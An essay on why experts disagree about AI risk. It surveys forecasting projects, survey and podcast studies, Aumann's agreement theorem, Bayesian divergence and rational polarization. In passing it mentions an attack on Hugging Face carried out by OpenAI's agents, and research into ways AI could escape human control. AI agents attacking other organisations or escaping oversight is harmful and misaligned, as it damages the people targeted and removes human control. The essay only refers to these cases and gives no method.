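People can agree on a measure of AI progress and still expect very different futures. The projects in the table tried to combine their judgments, but few could show whether anyone's views had changed.

| Project | Fields | Form of exchange | Product | Views before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panels, 1963–64 | Engineering, physics, mathematics, economics and others | Anonymous questionnaires | Dates for inventions | Yes, but members and questions changed |
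| Tournament, 2022 | AI, biology, nuclear and climate specialists, superforecasters | Team debate with prizes | Probabilities of catastrophe | Yes |
| MTAIR, 2022 | AI safety, with outside experts | Joint map | Cruxes | No |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI safety researchers, superforecasters | Forum and video calls | Probabilities and cruxes | Yes |
| "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", 2025 | AI forecasters, computer scientists | Workshop and joint writing | Shared text | No |
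| GATE, 2025 | AI research, economics | Joint model | Simulated growth | No |
| Delphi study of AI risks, 2025 | Many, not reported separately | Anonymous questionnaires | Probabilities for 24 risks | Collected, but changes not published |
| Economic survey, 2025–26 | Economics, AI, policy, superforecasters | None | Conditional forecasts | No |
| LEAP, since 2025 | Computer science, economics, industry, policy | None | Monthly forecasts | Yes, on repeated questions |
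| AAAI panel, 2008–09 | Mostly computer science | Meetings | Report | No |
| International AI Safety Report, since 2024 | Computer science, economics, law, policy and others | Drafting and review | Report | No |

Only four of the eleven cases have published forecasts from the same group on more than one date. The RAND panels' answers moved closer together, though partly because the organisers reworded the questions. In the 2022 tournament, the gap on extinction from AI roughly halved, but more than half of the experts dropped out. In the 2023 collaboration, a gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The gap between LEAP's experts and superforecasters on AI's importance halved, although the two groups didn't debate each other.

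A joint report shows that its signatories accepted the text, but they may have done so without changing their beliefs. A change in a survey's median forecast does not show agreement either, because respondents could disagree just as much as before. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date for high-level machine intelligence in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 in a 2018 paper to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

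### Whether more information changes minds

If people disagree because some of them lack information, those who know least should change their views most when they hear the arguments. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) tested this on an audience at Harvard. Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

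| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers changed their estimates the most. But before the event, familiarity with the topic had no significant relationship with people's estimates, so a lack of information can't have been the main reason they disagreed. Afterwards, people who knew less tended to give higher estimates, so the event had moved newcomers away from the experts.

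This is weak evidence about expert disagreement, because only two of the ten experts changed their answers. The study also had no control group, one of its two researchers gave the talk, which was about extinction, and the audience had chosen to attend. Their average estimate was already 50.5% before the talk began.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the 111 AI experts surveyed fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts knew the fewest AI safety concepts. Learning these concepts may make people more worried, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to learn them.

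The 2023 collaboration is a better test, and its skeptics hardly changed their views despite weeks of work. Missing information therefore seems to explain newcomers' responses better than it explains disputes among people who have studied the subject.

Misunderstanding explains little of that gap either, since each side could list most of the other's arguments. But the skeptics left out at least one. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that their description of the concerned group's position omitted that group's first argument, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

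### Facts, causes, values and definitions

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the sources of disagreement about AI's risks in eight years of conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast. For the 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to break each guest's arguments into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, values or definitions. They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists' and looked for premises that could not both be true.

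The table shows what the two sides disagreed about in three debates, counting only disagreements that did not follow from other disagreements. The numbers in brackets are each type's share of all the premises. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
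| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make other systems' failures recoverable. In the debate about relationships, by contrast, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but questions whether comfort from an artificial partner is as valuable as human contact.

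Speakers often support their arguments with facts that nobody disputes, which makes the low share for facts less surprising. The share for values may also be too low, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated and the models had to infer them. If a model supplied a value everyone shares, it would hide any real conflict. *Why They Disagree* answers this objection by pointing to the 2023 collaboration, where opponents talked for weeks and no moral conflict emerged. But the collaboration asked for probabilities, which gave people little occasion to express their values. Values mattered more when the 2025 Delphi study asked who was responsible for addressing risks, and when the economic survey asked about a job guarantee.

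Unclear definitions can create disagreement or hide it. In the podcast's debate about existential risk, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for relationships. In most pairs from those two debates, one person could consistently accept both conclusions.

The level of harm a question asks about can change which group sounds more worried. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In the 2022 tournament, which asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, superforecasters were much less worried than AI specialists. Four years of AI progress and a different set of experts may explain part of the reversal.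 But definitions cannot explain the gap between 20% and 0.12%, because both groups in 2023 used the same detailed definition.

### Base rates and long arguments

The groups in the 2023 collaboration drew on different base rates. One relied on how slowly the world usually changes, and the other on the extinctions that followed humans' arrival. Two other cases support this explanation. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same estimate for extinction from natural causes, for which there is a long record, and economists' growth forecasts stayed close to past growth.

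The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. The podcast data only slightly support a general difference of this kind, since pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests that the long arguments may result from the disagreement rather than cause it. Skeptics need only point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. People who expect it to happen have to explain why the future will differ from the past, and that takes more steps. A third commenter replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with good forecasting records.

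### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two rational people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability, even if their evidence is completely different, as long as two conditions hold. The first is that they have the same prior, which is the probability they would assign before seeing any evidence. The second is that their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning each person knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

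Suppose two people have a coin of unknown bias, and both initially consider every degree of bias equally likely. Each privately tosses it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

People with more complicated evidence may need several exchanges, but they don't need to talk indefinitely. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that two people with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a difference of five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400 bits, or about a line of text.

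The concerned and skeptical participants exchanged far more than that over eight weeks, and they knew each other's forecasts, so too little conversation is a poor explanation for their disagreement. The common prior is the assumption that most clearly fails. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information have no basis for different probabilities. But nobody has found a common rule for choosing which past cases to use in estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

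The participants may also have doubted each other's rationality. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's judgment may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

The theorem also helps show when a Delphi study should work. Aumann remarks that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense if they differ in information, but not if they differ in their priors. In the 1964 study, the other panelists could learn from a minority's argument about treating embryos, but no such argument can give two people the same prior.

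### How the same evidence can widen a gap

Even people who interpret evidence in the same way can move further apart. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose the concerned and skeptical groups both accept evidence with a ratio of 5. The concerned group's odds rise from 1 to 4 to 5 to 4, or about 56%. The skeptics' odds rise from 1 to 832 to about 1 to 166, or 0.6%. The gap grows from 20 to 55 percentage points, although both groups updated correctly.

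The table shows what happens if more independent evidence of the same strength arrives.

| Pieces of evidence | Concerned | Skeptical | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.6% | 55 |
| 2 | 86% | 3% | 83 |
| 3 | 97% | 13% | 84 |
| 4 | 99.4% | 43% | 56 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 79% | 21 |

The gap returns to about its original size only after the fifth piece. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would instead narrow the gap to less than five points, with the groups at 4.8% and 0.02%. So a change in the gap is a poor measure of whether people have learned anything.

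Evidence may therefore arrive too late. Five independent warnings that strong might not come before the catastrophe, and the best shared crux from 2023 would close only about 5% of the gap. The "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" camps had similar expectations for the near future, so events in the next few years may do little to distinguish between their views.

Some useful evidence could still come early. In a footnote to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively. Views can also converge within months, at least on AI's importance, as LEAP's narrowing gap shows.

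### Rational polarization

People's views sometimes move further apart after they see the same evidence. In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a breakdown that engineers had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents more certain that it was not.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that people can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence, though many psychologists have regarded this as irrational. In one of their examples, a high cholesterol reading suggests one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and another if it is high. Two doctors who agree on this but expect different blood sugar levels will each become more confident in a different diagnosis after seeing the same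 cholesterol reading.

This requires a third factor, such as blood sugar, that affects what the evidence means. When Jern and colleagues simulated situations with such a factor and chose the probabilities at random, beliefs diverged in about 5–12% of cases. They claim only that Plous's results don't prove irrationality, not that this explains them.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could similarly divide people who agree about everything the agents did. Those who blame neglected cybersecurity might conclude that ordinary precautions are enough and become less worried about a catastrophe, while those who blame the way companies train their agents might become more worried.

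Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, tries to explain why people can often predict which way their own views will move, for instance when they choose a university where most people hold a particular opinion. Standard Bayesian models rule this out for rational people, because someone who expects to become more confident later should already be more confident now.

Dorst's explanation is that some evidence is easier to interpret than other evidence. Suppose someone has to decide whether letters can fill the gaps in a word puzzle, and half of such puzzles have a solution. If they find one, they know the answer, but if they don't, they may have missed it, so Dorst thinks they can reasonably stay close to 50%. Say they find a solution a quarter of the time and otherwise drop to 45% confidence that there is one. Their average confidence is then 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45%, or about 59%, so they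 can expect to become more confident just by looking.

A researcher who spends years looking for ways that AI could escape human control may be in the same position, because finding one is clear evidence and finding none is ambiguous. A skeptic who looks for flaws in arguments about AI risk could drift toward the opposite view. Each search may make that person more accurate on the specific question they are studying, even as many searches move the two people's views far apart. Nobody has tested whether this explains how views about AI develop.

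Not every kind of polarization is rational under these theories. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public evidence can push rational people to opposite extremes on several issues at once, but that some stronger forms of polarization are inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning.

### Loyalty to a group or career

In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), simulated scientists who all share honest evidence can still split into lasting camps if they trust evidence less when it comes from someone whose beliefs are further from their own. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several beliefs, so that scientists who disagree on one subject also start to distrust each other on other subjects. Simulated scientists who trust everyone's evidence equally always end up agreeing.

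The 2023 collaboration fits this account fairly well, because both groups expected to learn most if people who already shared their outlook changed their minds. The longer model might also explain why participants in the 2022 tournament who worried about AI tended to worry about nuclear weapons and biology too, although a belief that civilisation is fragile would have the same effect.

Career and financial incentives may also help disagreement persist. One commenter on the collaboration argues that AI safety researchers have more to lose by changing their minds than superforecasters do, because if the researchers are right, their work is among the most important in history. Staff at AI companies have financial reasons to expect fast progress.

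But LEAP's computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts on most questions, which would be surprising if employers largely determined people's views. The AI Futures Project has also publicly moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, despite being known for a scenario set in 2027.

### Whether experts should move towards each other

Philosophers have asked what people should do when someone equally capable disagrees with them. In a standard example, two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each owes $43 while the other gets $45. Because they are equally good at arithmetic, each should become less confident. The view that people should move towards their peers' opinions is called conciliationism. Critics have called it untenable, but Justin still defends it in *More Hope for Conciliationism*.

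Experts can avoid this conclusion by denying that their opponents are peers. A superforecaster may have a better forecasting record and an AI researcher may know more about AI, so each has a reason to discount the other's judgment. Cocchiaro and Trpin argue in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement* that peers need only roughly similar abilities and evidence, and that scientists can often meet this standard.

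Cocchiaro and Trpin also think scientists sometimes have good reasons to hold firm. If two teams favour different causes of a rare disease, it may be better for each to pursue its own idea than for both to settle early on a compromise that could be wrong. Cocchiaro and Trpin therefore favour compromise when no more evidence will arrive, as with the restaurant bill, and holding firm when research will continue.

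Because research on AI will continue, both camps have reason to keep working on their own theories. But a government that has to decide this year cannot wait for the results. It may reasonably give both camps some weight, even while the researchers refuse to compromise.

### Whether lasting disagreement is useful

The best argument for lasting disagreement is that it can keep people's errors independent, so that averaging their judgments removes some of the error. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. For example, the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" camps agreed about when AI would make scientific discoveries on its own, and both were proved wrong within a year.

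However, two camps provide fewer independent opinions than they have members. If each camp has 11 people who mostly trust one another, their 22 forecasts may contain little more information than two. People who disagree out of loyalty can also hold on to an error long after the evidence has refuted it.

Disagreement can also leave officials without guidance, though how much guidance they lose depends on the decision. Suppose a government values preventing an AI catastrophe at $100 trillion, about a year of world output, and everyone agrees that a policy would halve the risk. If the risk is 20%, the policy is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 trillion, or $10 trillion. If the risk is 0.12%, it is worth $60 billion.

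Both camps should support the policy if it costs $10 billion, as better testing of AI systems might, and neither should support it at $20 trillion. If it costs $1 trillion, as a long pause in AI development might, the government has to decide how much weight to give each estimate.
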